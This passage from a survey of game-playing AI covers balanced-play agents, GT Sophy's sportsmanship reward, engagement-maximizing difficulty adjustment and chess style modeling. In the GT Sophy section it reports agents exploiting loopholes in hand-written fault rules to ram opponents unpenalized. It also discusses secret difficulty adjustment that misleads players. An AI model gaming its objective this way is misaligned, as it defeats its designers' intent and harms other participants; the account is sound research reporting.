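An average gain of zero can mean that an opponent wins half the games and loses the other half, or that they draw every game, which is a very different experience. The positive version's balance comes mostly from draws, which made up 54 percent of its games. Its opponents won about a quarter of the time, compared with 2 percent against the ordinary agent. Fujita's standard doesn't distinguish these cases either, since it treats a match with only draws as perfectly adjusted.

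The balance also depends on how much stronger the agent is than its opponent. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave acknowledge that Minibal will tend to lose to an equally strong opponent, because its search aims at something other than winning and keeps the game close to a loss. Much weaker opponents still lose overall. Against a plain tree search with no trained network, the positive version had a gain of 38, compared with 100 for the ordinary agent. This may be partly because the networks learned from games between capable players, and their values are less reliable in positions that very weak play produces. Training a network specifically for balanced play remains an open problem.

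Cohen-Solal and Cazenave's remedy for weak opponents is to give Minibal less time. With one second per move instead of 20, its gain against the plain tree search fell to 2.2. This doesn't work for an ordinary agent, which won 99.6 percent of its games with a hundredth of a second per move. Even with Minibal, someone has to choose a thinking time that suits the opponent, and Minibal's main advantage over AlphaDDA was that it needed no such setting. They also suggest first choosing a network close to the player's level and letting Minibal close the remaining gap, which again requires estimating that level.

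Another problem is that Minibal may pass up an easy win. If the search has proved that one move wins by a large margin but only estimates that another wins narrowly, the positive version plays the second and may lose if the estimate is wrong. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave argue that the positive version never concedes a game on purpose, because it first makes sure that it expects to win. They accept that a loss could look artificial if it had passed up an obvious win, such as a checkmate in one move.

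They therefore tried a rule that always takes a proven win. It raised the average gain from −3.0 to 9.8, equivalent to a score of about 55 percent or a lead of 34 rating points. The rule also makes the agent take wins that are too many moves ahead for a person to have noticed, which makes games less balanced than necessary. They propose applying it only to wins within a few moves and, if necessary, shortening the agent's thinking time to offset the extra wins.

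Cohen-Solal and Cazenave expect people to keep playing and learn more if they lose narrowly and win more often, but they infer this from games between programs. They write that a proper study with human players was beyond their means, and AlphaDDA's opponents were all programs too. Unlike a program, a person who sees the agent ignore a winning move, or draws with it for the fifth time, may realize it is holding back and stop caring about the result.

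## Gran Turismo Sophy: teaching a racing agent sportsmanship

Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) always tries to win, unlike AlphaDDA and Minibal, which give up part of their advantage to keep a game close. But its designers limited how it may treat other drivers. Sony's research arm, Sony AI, built it with Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the Gran Turismo racing games for PlayStation.

When a driver rams another car in a race, human judges called stewards decide afterward whether to punish the driver. Drivers accept a little accidental contact, and stewards consider the context, such as how the contact affected the cars. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe the rules as ambiguous and the stewards' decisions as subjective. The game reports that the agent has touched another car, but not who was at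 fault.

People who know the game well also disagree about good driving. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of agents to ten such people and asked which agent was better at winning within the rules and with good sportsmanship. The ten agreed with one another 79 percent of the time.

### The reward, term by term

Ten times a second, GT Sophy chooses how far to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. Its input includes the shape of the next six seconds of track, the state of its own car, and the exact position, speed and acceleration of nearby cars. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its policy to collect more reward. With Wurman and colleagues' settings, a reward loses half its weight for every 6.6 seconds of delay.

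Lap time is the obvious measure of speed, but the agent would receive it only once per lap. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded progress along the course instead, and GT Sophy's designers adopted the idea. Progress alone did not teach the agent to race. Behind a fast car, it learned to follow, because following earned large rewards without the risk of a crash. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a bonus for passing. The full reward is a weighted sum of these terms, with weights that the researchers set by hand for each track:

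| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Progress | Meters gained along the center line since the last decision, or zero while off course |
| Off-course penalty | Time off course, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Tire-slip penalty | How much the tires slide in a direction other than the one they point in |
| Passing bonus | Meters gained on each nearby opponent, with meters lost counting as negative |
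| Any-collision penalty | A fixed amount for touching another car, whoever is at fault |
| Rear-end penalty | The square of the difference in velocity when the agent hits a car in front |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | A fixed extra amount for contact that is probably the agent's fault |

The last term applied only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks. It covered rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, and any contact in a curve unless the opponent had run into the agent from behind. Sarthe also had a milder off-course penalty and no tire-slip penalty.

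At 180 km/h, the car covers 5 meters between decisions, so its progress reward is 5 before weighting. If a rival just ahead covers only 4 meters in that time, the gap shrinks by 1 meter and the passing bonus is 1. The agent loses the same amount when the rival gains a meter, so it can't collect bonuses by repeatedly letting a car pass and overtaking it again. The penalty for rear-ending a car is 25 times as large at a speed difference of 10 meters per second as at 2.

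No term in the reward penalizes blocking. The passing bonus encourages defensive driving, because the agent loses reward when a rival gains ground. Yet in Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer sportsmanlike conduct*, project leader Peter Wurman gave obstructing a legitimate pass as an example of bad sportsmanship. The reward addresses sportsmanship involving contact, and the researchers relied on people to catch other unsporting behavior.

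### Finding a collision penalty that worked

*Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic, 2022), written by three of GT Sophy's developers, describes the designs they tried. At first they penalized the agent for every collision. In tests against some of Polyphony Digital's best drivers, the agent was sometimes too cautious, braking near opponents or giving way to them. To demonstrate the effect, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, then drove on alone.

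This was a sensible response to the reward. Suppose that racing alongside a rival for a few seconds earns 10 points and carries a 2 percent chance of contact, including contact that the rival causes. If the penalty for contact is 100 points, the expected penalty is only 2 points, so the agent stays alongside. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points raises the expected penalty to 20, and the agent does better by keeping away from other cars.

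The team then tried to penalize only collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a model to assign blame but had too few labeled collisions, so they wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes, and the agent learned to hit opponents in ways that the rules did not count as its fault. An agent that gains places by ramming will tend to find the collisions that the rules do not penalize. Just over a week before GT Sophy's first public race, the agents were pushing cars out of the way and blocking aggressively in a test at Polyphony Digital. The feedback was that officials would throw them out of a real event.

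In the remaining week, the developers combined the two approaches. They penalized every contact slightly, which closed the loopholes, and added larger penalties for rear-ending and, at Sarthe, for unsporting collisions. Because the larger penalties applied to specific kinds of bad driving, the agent had less reason to avoid other cars altogether.

Besides the changes to the reward, MacAlpine and colleagues credit better opponents in training and greater skill at driving near other cars for making later agents less timid than the first ones. In the example above, an agent skilled enough to reduce the chance of contact from 2 percent to 0.5 percent would lose only 5 points on average under the 1,000-point penalty, so it would stay alongside its rival. The early agents might have remained timid even with the final reward.

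Wurman and colleagues tested the penalties separately on the later agent. Removing some or all of them made it notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged the resulting agents much too unsportsmanlike. Ma and colleagues list a more recent version of the reward with the same structure, including a penalty for any contact and a more complex one based on an attempt to determine fault.

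### Opponents to practice against

Self-play was not enough to prepare GT Sophy for racing against people. A human may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. An agent that has raced only copies of itself doesn't expect this and hits the car from behind. The stewards then penalize the agent, even though the human's early braking created the situation. Wurman and colleagues point out that in chess or Go, one player's poor move doesn't get the other player penalized.

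The researchers trained the agent against a mix of earlier agents and the game's slower built-in drivers. They also set up situations that rarely arise by chance. For instance, to practice passing from another car's slipstream, the agent needs an opponent a suitable distance ahead on a long straight. If that opponent always drives on the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left.

MacAlpine and colleagues compared three groups of training opponents. They trained five agents from scratch with each group, then raced them in teams of four at Sarthe against the version of GT Sophy that competed in October 2021.

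| Training opponents | Result against the October GT Sophy |
|---|---|
| Built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | The best team scores and the fewest questionable collisions |
| Built-in drivers only | Middling scores and many collisions |
| Earlier agents prone to causing accidents | Uncompetitive, because the agents avoided other cars |

The agents that practiced against aggressive drivers had learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, which the developers call a kind of "learned helplessness." They attribute the second group's collisions to a lack of variety, since the built-in drivers had not prepared those agents for any other kind of opponent. Wurman and colleagues describe that group as too aggressive, but a count of collisions can't show whether the agents were aggressive or clumsy.

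The comparison gave the mixed group an advantage, because its agents had trained with the same kinds of opponents as the October GT Sophy and were probably better prepared for its style. None of the agents in the experiment raced people. Still, an agent's behavior depends on more than the collision penalties, because it learns from its opponents how likely a collision is.

People also chose which agent would race. GT Sophy's skills kept fluctuating late in training, so the team saved thousands of policies and filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off course. A committee reviewed the results and videos of the remaining candidates. The finalists then raced against test drivers at Polyphony Digital, and the team considered the drivers' impressions when choosing. GT Sophy's good conduct came partly from this selection, because people could reject agents with faults that the reward did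 not measure.

### Two races against champions

On July 2, 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of Japan's best Gran Turismo players on three tracks. A win earned 10 points and last place earned 1, and the final race, at Sarthe, counted double. The agents led 40 to 38 after two races, but the humans took first and second place at Sarthe and won the event 86 to 70. MacAlpine and colleagues report two collision infractions and one warning for the agents, and one collision infraction for the humans.

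Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) identifies three faults at Sarthe:

- One car spun out when it switched in mid-corner from a policy for driving alone to one for driving in traffic.
- The agents drove too slowly when another car was 40 to 80 meters ahead, a situation they had rarely met in training.
- One agent passed Tomoaki Yamanaka on the last lap, then braked and let him back by. Its training opponents had never been able to catch up once they fell behind, so it had little experience of being overtaken.

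Michael Spranger, then Sony AI's chief operating officer, told Digital Trends that the agents had been too aggressive in testing and then lost because they were too timid. According to the technical account, they lost mostly because of gaps in their experience. The developers trained a single policy for both kinds of driving, added the missing situations to training, and built stronger, well-behaved practice opponents.

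In the rematch on October 21, against the same players on the same tracks, GT Sophy took the top two places in every race and won 104 to 52. J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineering professor who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022) that it was the closest thing he knew of to a published claim that AI can compete evenly with human racers.

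The evidence of good conduct is weaker. At Sarthe in October, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These counts are too small to show which side drove more fairly, and they come from the developers, whose companies also organized both events. The team also used a separate policy for the first 2,100 meters of that race, because eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a tight series of corners, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. In a friendly race afterward, they used the starting policy throughout and got similar results, so the gentler driving does not seem to have hurt the agents' performance much.

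GT Sophy remained poor at strategy. It overtook on a straight at the first opportunity, even if its rival still had room to pass it back. It also fought to overtake cars that would soon have to slow down for a penalty. This may be partly because it gave little weight to rewards more than a few seconds away.

### From champion to product

An agent that beats champions is not necessarily a good opponent for other players. Emily Jones, a world finalist who took part in the time trials, told Scientific American that competing with GT Sophy impressed her but made her feel a little powerless.

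In February 2023, Sony AI and Polyphony Digital released GT Sophy in Gran Turismo 7 as a limited trial on four circuits, with several difficulty levels. Spranger described its driving as "competitive but polite." According to Wurman, they had trained it to stay within the lines because the earlier version sometimes put two tires on the grass, which the game allows but a driver couldn't quite do in a real race car.

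Players' accounts provide some independent evidence, although they come from enthusiasts rather than a representative sample. A writer for the fan site GTPlanet who tried GT Sophy before the release lost both races but had more fun than in a long time. GT Sophy waited for safe chances to pass, and the writer noticed only one unnatural move. Opinions of the trial were mixed in Theufcveteran's thread *Your Experiences With GT Sophy* on the site's forum. One player reported that the cars often rammed them at higher difficulties and drove with "a lot of skill but no etiquette." Another said GT Sophy mostly just bumped into them.

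Another common complaint was that the field was too spread out. The GT Sophy cars differed so much in performance that they rarely competed with one another for position, and good players passed most of them on the first lap.

Some players also found GT Sophy's reactions inhuman. One described it following a tenth of a second behind through braking and cornering, which no person could do without knowing what the driver ahead would do. The 2021 agent responded within about 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 that Wurman and colleagues cite for professional athletes. They retrained it with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, and it still set superhuman lap times. But they tested the delayed agent only alone on the track, with no other drivers to react to, so the result does not address the complaint.

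Version 2.0 became a permanent part of the game in November 2023. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that it covers more than 340 cars and nine tracks. One player in the forum thread wrote that GT Sophy drove perfectly during the trial and people needed far more powerful cars to beat it, whereas version 2.0 drove less perfectly in roughly equal cars. The player also called it clean but aggressive, and better behaved than most people in online races. It was slower than good online opponents, even on the expert setting, because it eased off in fast corners that a driver should take at full throttle. Sony AI's retrospective does not explain how the company made it slower.

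Version 2.1 followed in March 2025. It let players choose GT Sophy's cars, tuning and tire wear, and race against it on any of 19 tracks. Sony AI (2025) also said it had trained the agent for greater "sportsmanship, finesse, and temperament," but gave no measurements.

Version 3.0 arrived in December 2025 as part of a $29.99 add-on, according to PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III & Power Pack DLC available December 4*. Gran Turismo's *In Pursuit Of The True Racing Experience* (2025) advertises close racing, with cars nose to tail. That would address the complaint about spread-out fields, but the seller's description isn't evidence of how version 3.0 behaves.

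### Letting a language model write the reward

GT Sophy's reward took experts years to refine. Ma and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, tested whether language models could produce one from a single instruction: to win races while obeying the rules and "maintaining good sportsmanship." Their system repeated four steps:

1. A language model wrote ten reward functions as computer code.
2. The researchers trained an agent on each of the five that best fit earlier judgments of good driving.
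3. A second model compared the agents, using video and driving data, and picked the best.
4. One of the researchers watched that agent and wrote feedback for the next round.

After four rounds, they trained a final agent at full length. They ran the whole process ten times and raced the final agents against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, starting from last place. An agent failed if it spent more time touching other cars, or more time off course, than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All ten runs passed, and three produced agents that finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the feedback instead of the researcher, only three of ten runs passed.

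Time in contact is a common proxy for sportsmanship, and *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno et al., 2025) also uses it. But like the any-collision penalty, it does not account for who was at fault, and it misses blocking without contact. Passing the test against built-in drivers is also weak evidence of how an agent would race against people, since in the earlier experiment agents trained only with such drivers collided often when they raced other opponents.

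Another result shows how sensitive an agent's conduct is to the reward weights. Ma and colleagues took a reward function that had produced a poor agent and adjusted its weights until its scores almost perfectly tracked those of a successful reward function. The retrained agent finished higher but collided more.

### Customizing a trained driver

Changing the reward normally means training the agent again. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-MPPI*, changed GT Sophy's behavior without retraining it. They chose the habit that the developers had corrected for the public release, driving partly on the grass. Before each action, their method simulates many possible sequences of steering and acceleration and scores each one by

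new reward + w × log π(a)

summed over the actions in the sequence. Here the new reward penalizes leaving the course, π(a) is the probability that GT Sophy's own policy gives to action a, and w is a weight. The second term favors actions that GT Sophy would probably take, so it preserves what the agent learned without requiring access to the original reward. GT Sophy's policy plays much the same role here as the human anchor policy does in piKL.

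| Driver | Average lap time | Off-course steps per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Original GT Sophy | 117.8 s | 93 |
| Customized with Residual-MPPI | 122.9 s | 4 |
| Retrained with an added penalty | 130.0 s | 1 |

The retrained driver needed 80,000 laps of data and became overly cautious. Without the second term, the customized driver could not finish a lap. As Wang and colleagues point out, a car that only has to stay on the course can do so by standing still. An early GT Sophy similarly avoided collisions by pulling over.

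Sony AI's claim that the method needs as few as 100 laps of data covers only the final adjustment. The simulation first had to learn how the car moves, which took about 2,000 laps, still a small fraction of 80,000. Wang and colleagues measured only lap times and time off course, so it is unknown whether the method could also make GT Sophy fairer to other drivers.

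## Difficulty adjustment in commercial games: keeping people playing

Players choose GT Sophy's difficulty level themselves. Many commercial games instead adjust their difficulty automatically, usually without telling players, and their makers judge the result by whether people keep playing. Most of these systems change how much health a player finds, which puzzle comes next or who joins a match, and have no agent that chooses moves. But they have produced far more evidence from human players than AlphaDDA and Minibal, whose designers also assumed that people prefer a close contest.

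### Measure, compare, adjust

Difficulty adjustment works like a thermostat. The game measures something about the player, compares it with a target and changes a setting to reduce the difference. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (Tripathi and Kapralos, 2026) traces the idea to early teaching programs. A typical rule might slow the presentation by 20 percent whenever the student's accuracy dropped below 70 percent.

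Robin Hunicke's Hamlet, a research system from the mid-2000s, applied this loop to a shooting game. It used recent damage to estimate how likely the player was to run out of health, and it could respond by supplying more health. Suppose the damage from the next fight is normally distributed, with a mean of 35 health points and a standard deviation of 15, and the game steps in when the chance of death passes 40 percent. A player with 50 points has a 16 percent chance of dying, so the game does nothing. A player with 35 points has a 50 percent chance, and a health pack worth 15 points lowers it to 16 percent.

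The director in Left 4 Dead, a 2008 zombie shooter for teams of four, regulates pace instead. It keeps an estimate of each player's stress that rises when zombies injure the player and falls in quiet moments. After a peak, the director holds back ordinary zombies for a while, then lets the pressure build again. It is designed to alternate tension and relief rather than to keep the chance of survival fixed.

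Tripathi and Kapralos class the director among systems that adapt quickly but infer little about the player, and that optimize for engagement more than learning. It would give the same help to a player who keeps dying because they never noticed the better weapon as to one with slow reactions.

### Flow as the target

Designers usually justify these systems with the concept of flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for the absorption people feel when a task stretches their ability without exceeding it. People get bored when a task is too easy and frustrated when it is too hard. Because players improve with practice, a game has to get harder to keep them absorbed.

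A designer can use flow to decide whether to make a game harder or easier, but not to set a numerical target. *DL-DDA* (2021) describes one attempt by Yannakakis and Hallam to find such a target for games in which computer-controlled opponents hunt the player. They measured how much the length of a game varies. Games are all long if the hunters are too weak and all short if they are too strong, but their length varies when the difficulty is suitable.

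### Electronic Arts: maximizing expected play

Hamlet adjusted the game once a player was in trouble. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue and colleagues, 2017) argues that without a numerical objective, nobody can work out how large such an adjustment should be. The system it describes, which ran in several Electronic Arts games, maximizes how long a player stays in the game, a quantity that *DL-DDA* describes as the expected number of rounds.

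Xue and colleagues represent progress through a game with levels as a graph. Each state records which level the player has reached and how many times they have tried it. After a round, the player moves on to the next level, tries the same one again or quits. Let w be the chance of winning the round, c₁ the chance of quitting after a win and c₂ the chance of quitting after a loss. The expected number of rounds, counting the current one, is

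V = 1 + w × (1 − c₁) × V(next level) + (1 − w) × (1 − c₂) × V(retry)

The game can estimate the quitting rates from data on earlier players. It can then work backward from the last level, choosing for each state the difficulty that makes V largest.

Suppose players quit after 2 percent of wins and 10 percent of losses, no matter how many times they have tried the level. The table compares a level that leads to an expected 20 more rounds with the last level in the game.

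| Chance of winning each round | Expected rounds, 20 more after a win | Expected rounds, last level |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.6 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 20.3 | 1.2 |

If the objective is to prolong play, without measuring enjoyment, it favors easy wins in the middle of the game, because a player who quits after a loss misses everything still to come. On the last level, the same objective favors making the level as hard as possible, because a win ends the game. Real quitting rates also depend on the difficulty and on how often the player has already failed, so the best setting can lie between the extremes.

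Xue and colleagues report that the system increased engagement by up to 9 percent, with a neutral effect on revenue. Engagement here measures continued play, which is what the system was optimizing. The result therefore shows that the optimization worked, but not whether players enjoyed the extra rounds.

A method like this requires an estimate of how hard each level is, which game-playing agents can help provide before release. *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players* (Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2021) used agents to predict what share of people would pass each level of Angry Birds Dream Blast and what share would quit. An agent's best attempts could predict human results better than its average attempt.

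### Easier puzzles for players about to quit

A later experiment also measured how much players spent. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, tracked more than 300,000 players of a free mobile puzzle game for 12 weeks. The game resembles Candy Crush Saga, in which players match colored pieces to complete levels in order. The operator of the studied game gave increasingly easy puzzles to players it identified as likely to quit. A randomly chosen control group got the usual puzzles, whatever their risk of quitting.

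The game earns money from advertising and from players who pay to skip waits or buy aids that make a level easier. A player who fails a level loses one of five lives, and each life takes 30 minutes to return. Every 20 levels, starting at level 40, a gate blocks further progress for five days unless the player pays about a dollar.

People who got easier puzzles bought fewer aids in the round they were playing. But they played more that day and were more likely to return later, and their total spending rose, even on the first day. The extra retention showed up especially in purchases that opened more of the game, such as paying to pass the gates. Spending rose most among people who had bought something before.

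This is good evidence about behavior, because the operator assigned the treatment at random. Ascarza and colleagues did not measure enjoyment, and their results show why behavior is a poor substitute for it. Easier puzzles brought more players to a five-day wait, which the company had added so that it could sell a way to skip it. A player who pays to skip the wait may love the game or may just resent waiting, and purchase data don't distinguish between the two.

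The treatment also only made the game easier. It supports the idea that frustration drives people away, but it doesn't test whether players who win too easily would stay longer if the game became harder. Roohi and colleagues cite research on an educational game in which players were more engaged when the game was easier, which fits poorly with the theory that people want a balanced challenge.

### Do people enjoy an even match?

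Chess is a more direct test because every player has a rating. Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi (2012), in *The Importance of Challenge for the Enjoyment of Intrinsically Motivated, Goal-Directed Activities*, note that the theory of optimal challenge came from early interviews, and that later research on a wider range of activities did not consistently support it. They therefore studied a single activity, internet chess. How challenging players found a game strongly predicted how much they enjoyed it, and they enjoyed games against stronger opponents more than games against weaker ones.

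*7% better* (A Learning Day, 2014) reports secondhand that researchers collected data for a week on more than 1,000 games, and that players reported the most enjoyment against opponents about 7 percent better than themselves. Enjoyment fell only slowly as opponents became even stronger. If "7 percent better" means a rating 7 percent higher, a player rated 1500 would most enjoy facing someone rated 1605, against whom the Elo formula predicts a score of about 35 percent. An agent that aims for the player to score 50 percent would then be slightly too weak. The blog doesn't explain the figure, so it is a reason to test uneven targets but shouldn't be used as a target itself.

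The best opponent may also depend on the player. In *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivational orientations in the competitive context*, Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi predicted that the curve linking challenge to enjoyment would be more pronounced among people who play chess for its own sake than among those who play for external rewards.

*Leveling up fun* analyzes about 1.8 million votes on some 262,000 levels of a puzzle game, a racing game and a platform game. In all three, people preferred levels of intermediate difficulty. They also preferred levels that were about as hard as they had expected, and achievement mattered to them too. Two controlled experiments confirmed these influences. Like the chess research, this study measured what people liked rather than how long they kept playing. It also examined game levels, not opponents.

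### Matchmaking in Call of Duty

The largest experiments on close contests come from Call of Duty, Activision's series of online shooters, where the opponents are other people. Before a match, a program groups players into a lobby and divides them into teams. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) explains that the program prioritizes a good connection and a short wait, and also tries to group people of similar skill. In a lobby of 12 average players, replacing just one with someone better than 80 percent of the population gives that player's team a more than 70 percent chance of winning.

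In early 2024, Activision loosened the skill limits for half of the North American players of Modern Warfare III and left the other half on the usual settings. It compared the two groups after a month.

| Measure | Change with looser skill matching |
|---|---|
| Players returning within 14 days | Down for 90% of players, up for the most skilled 10% |
| Quitting during a match | Up for about 80% of players, down for the most skilled 10% |
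| Team Deathmatch games won by more than 30 points | Up at every skill level |
| Kills per minute | Down for the bottom 20–30%, up for the top 10%, otherwise about the same |

When Activision tightened the limits in another test, quitting fell for 90 percent of players, but highly skilled players had a worse experience, and the company did not adopt the change. Earlier, in the 2019 Modern Warfare, it had tried protecting only the least skilled quarter of players and loosening the limits for everyone else, but player numbers and hours played still fell within two weeks.

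Activision acknowledges that the drop in returning players may look small, but argues that it compounds because when the weakest players leave, the next weakest start losing most of the time and leave too. A one-month test can't establish how far that process would go. Friends with different settings could also play together, so the two groups overlapped somewhat, which would tend to blur the difference between them.

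Activision writes that it has no direct measure of fun and relies on signs such as continued play, quitting and player surveys. It reports that people describe matches as less fun when quitting is common or one team wins by a wide margin, which connects the experiment to enjoyment only indirectly. Looser matching might also add something players like, such as variety, that quitting rates don't capture.

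The results apply only partly to artificial opponents. When a matchmaker gives a strong player an easy match, somebody else gets a hard one, which is why the top 10 percent and everyone else wanted opposite settings. An agent can lose to a beginner repeatedly without spoiling anyone's game. It can also help break losing streaks. Activision calculates that in five perfectly even matches, about 3 percent of players will lose all five by chance. A matchmaker can't prevent that by making the matches more even, but an agent could play less strongly in the fifth.

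### Choosing the next Street Fighter opponent

In *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of matchmaking to artificial opponents in Street Fighter II, a one-on-one arcade fighting game. Citing Activision's paper among other research, they expected people to enjoy close fights against varied and skillful opponents, and then asked players directly whether they did.

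They first trained an archive of agents by reinforcement learning, varying the reward to produce different fighting styles. The basic reward depends on how much health each fighter loses. A defensive agent gets extra reward for firing projectiles and keeping its distance. A "newbie" agent is penalized heavily for using special moves, the strong attacks that require an exact sequence of buttons. Thirty percent of the training fights were against the game's built-in opponents, and the rest were against earlier versions of the agent. Self-play alone had produced agents that repeated the same crouching or jumping kick.

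A language model then picks each opponent. It receives the player's wins and losses, the styles they have faced and any comments they made after the last fight. Its instructions are to choose an easier opponent after a run of losses and a harder one after a run of wins, to vary the styles, and to give the player's comments the most weight. The player should usually win, but with some difficulty. The researchers chose a version of DeepSeek-R1 small enough to run on a laptop.

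Six people took part, including some with little gaming experience. Each fought five matches against opponents picked by the language model and five against opponents picked at random from the same archive. The researchers added waits of one to two minutes before the random matches to match the time the language model needed to choose. Overall enjoyment was 42.73 percent higher with the language model. Players also found the difficulty more suitable in those matches and tended to prefer them. Scores for diversity were about the same, probably because both sets of opponents came from the same varied archive.

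Wang and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because the sample was small. The 43 percent rise in the average score, from 1.5 to 2.14, also depends on their scale, which ran from 0 for "not enjoyable" to 3 for "very enjoyable." On a scale from 1 to 4, the same answers would give a rise of 26 percent. Random selection is easy to beat, since the opponents in the archive range from helpless to hard. A simple rule that raised the difficulty one step after a player won and lowered it one step after a loss might do as well as a language model, but the study did not test such a rule.

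It is hard to tell from wins and losses why a player is struggling. In *Beyond Asking*, Lu, Yuan and Wang (2026) had a language model profile players from a written record of their play in a shooting game, including the opportunities they passed up. Without a record of missed opportunities, a player who ignores items would look the same as one who never came across any. The system uses the profile to build the next level. On its difficulty scale, where a standard level is 0.5, a novice gets about 0.13 and an expert 0.57, so it can make the game harder as well as easier. In a pilot with 12 people, levels based on behavior scored higher than levels based on a questionnaire. In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that validated player models and sustained adaptation during play are still less established than game playing itself.

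### Whose interest the adjustment serves

A publisher earns more when people play longer, so rewarding a system for playing time serves the publisher. The player may also want to keep playing for much of the game, but then want something else. In the worked example above, the system can get more reward by withholding the last victory from someone who wants to finish. Many Call of Duty players have a similar objection, according to PCGamesN. They believe that skill-based matchmaking turns the game into a grind and often puts engagement ahead of fairness.

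Adjusting difficulty secretly can also mislead players about their skill. A player who beats a level on the twentieth attempt takes it as a sign of improvement, and would be wrong if the game had made the level easier. An opponent who secretly holds back devalues a win in the same way. *Leveling up fun* found that achievement motivates players, which suggests that discovering the help could spoil some of the enjoyment it was meant to create.

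Designers reply that adjustment mostly helps players who would quit at a fixed difficulty. Activision says that 80 to 90 percent of players place better, stay longer and quit less when matchmaking takes skill into account, and that the rest benefit from having people to play with. Ascarza and colleagues see an advantage in changing a puzzle because, unlike a notification or a discount, the change does not interrupt the game. That is a good reason to make adjustments unobtrusive, but designers can tell players that a game adjusts its difficulty and still not interrupt them at each change.

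In *Call of Duty Update* (2024), Activision partly disclosed its matchmaking method, telling players that it estimates their skill from kills, deaths, wins, losses and other results, and uses the estimate to choose both opponents and teammates. The experiments became public later that year, and PC Gamer covered them under the headline *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of Call of Duty players*, although the 50% referred only to players in North America.

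In 2025, players could openly try looser matching in a test version of Black Ops 7, and they loved it, according to PCGamesN. PC Gamer's *After warring with fans for years, Black Ops 7 will finally ditch aggressive skill-based matchmaking* reported that the developer, Treyarch, would make "minimal skill consideration" the default. At launch, most playlists used the looser matching and just one gave skill an important role, according to Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025). In July 2026, *Call of Duty is further reducing skill-based matchmaking* (Mahmoud, 2026) reported another reduction.

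This looks like the opposite of what Activision's experiment would support. One possible explanation is that the players who campaign about matchmaking are more skilled than average, and in the experiment the most skilled players did better with looser matching. Another is that people value knowing how the game chooses their opponents, even when the matches are less balanced. The reports give no figures on how many people returned, so they don't show whether the change drove away weaker players, as Activision had predicted.

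The next game in the series returned to matching by skill, at least in part. *Does Modern Warfare 4 Have SBMM or Open Matchmaking?* (Highton, 2026) first reported that the game had no playlists with looser skill matching. The article was corrected after a player found that some modes kept the same people together and mixed skill levels more widely, which the developers had not announced. GAMINGbible's *Call of Duty devs slap back at players* (2026) quotes one of the developers, Joe Cecot, who responded to complaints by saying that there is no "perfecting" matchmaking.

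Players look for hidden adjustment, and some object when they find it. But those who complain online are not a representative sample, and their complaints mix objections to the secrecy with objections to the effect on their results. An experiment could separate the two by giving all players the same adjustment, telling only half of them about it, and asking both groups how much they enjoyed the game.

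## Imitating one player's style in chess

Maia and Allie imitate the typical player of a given rating. Someone who wants to practice against a particular friend or rival needs a model of that person. Companies already offer bots named after real players, such as Play Magnus, after the champion Magnus Carlsen. The companies have not published their methods, but *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) suggests that these bots are just weakened engines.

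### Style once strength is accounted for

*Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) defines a player's style as a probability distribution over the whole games they could play. This definition makes strength part of style, since a player who stops leaving pieces undefended produces different games.

Comparing a player with others of the same rating helps separate style from skill. Suppose that in a certain kind of position, 60 percent of 1500-rated players capture and 40 percent retreat. A 1500-rated player who retreats 80 percent of the time has a preference that the rating doesn't explain. Style in this narrow sense is how a player consistently departs from the choices typical of their rating. If it exists, it should be possible to recognize players from their moves, and a model of one player should predict that player's moves better than a model of their rating does.

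### Recognizing players from their moves

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adapted to chess a method for recognizing speakers by voice. A network turns each move into a list of numbers, and a transformer combines the lists from one game into a vector of 512 numbers. A player's vector is the average of their game vectors. Training on 16,181 players moved the vectors of the same player's games closer together and those of different players' games farther apart.

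The method identifies a player by computing a vector from 100 of their games and finding the candidate whose vector, computed from 100 other games, is closest. The baseline in the table uses only five consecutive moves by the player from each game.

| Candidates | Moves used | Correct | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,844 Lichess players | Whole game | 98% | 93% |
| 2,844 Lichess players | After the first 15 moves | 86% | 24% |
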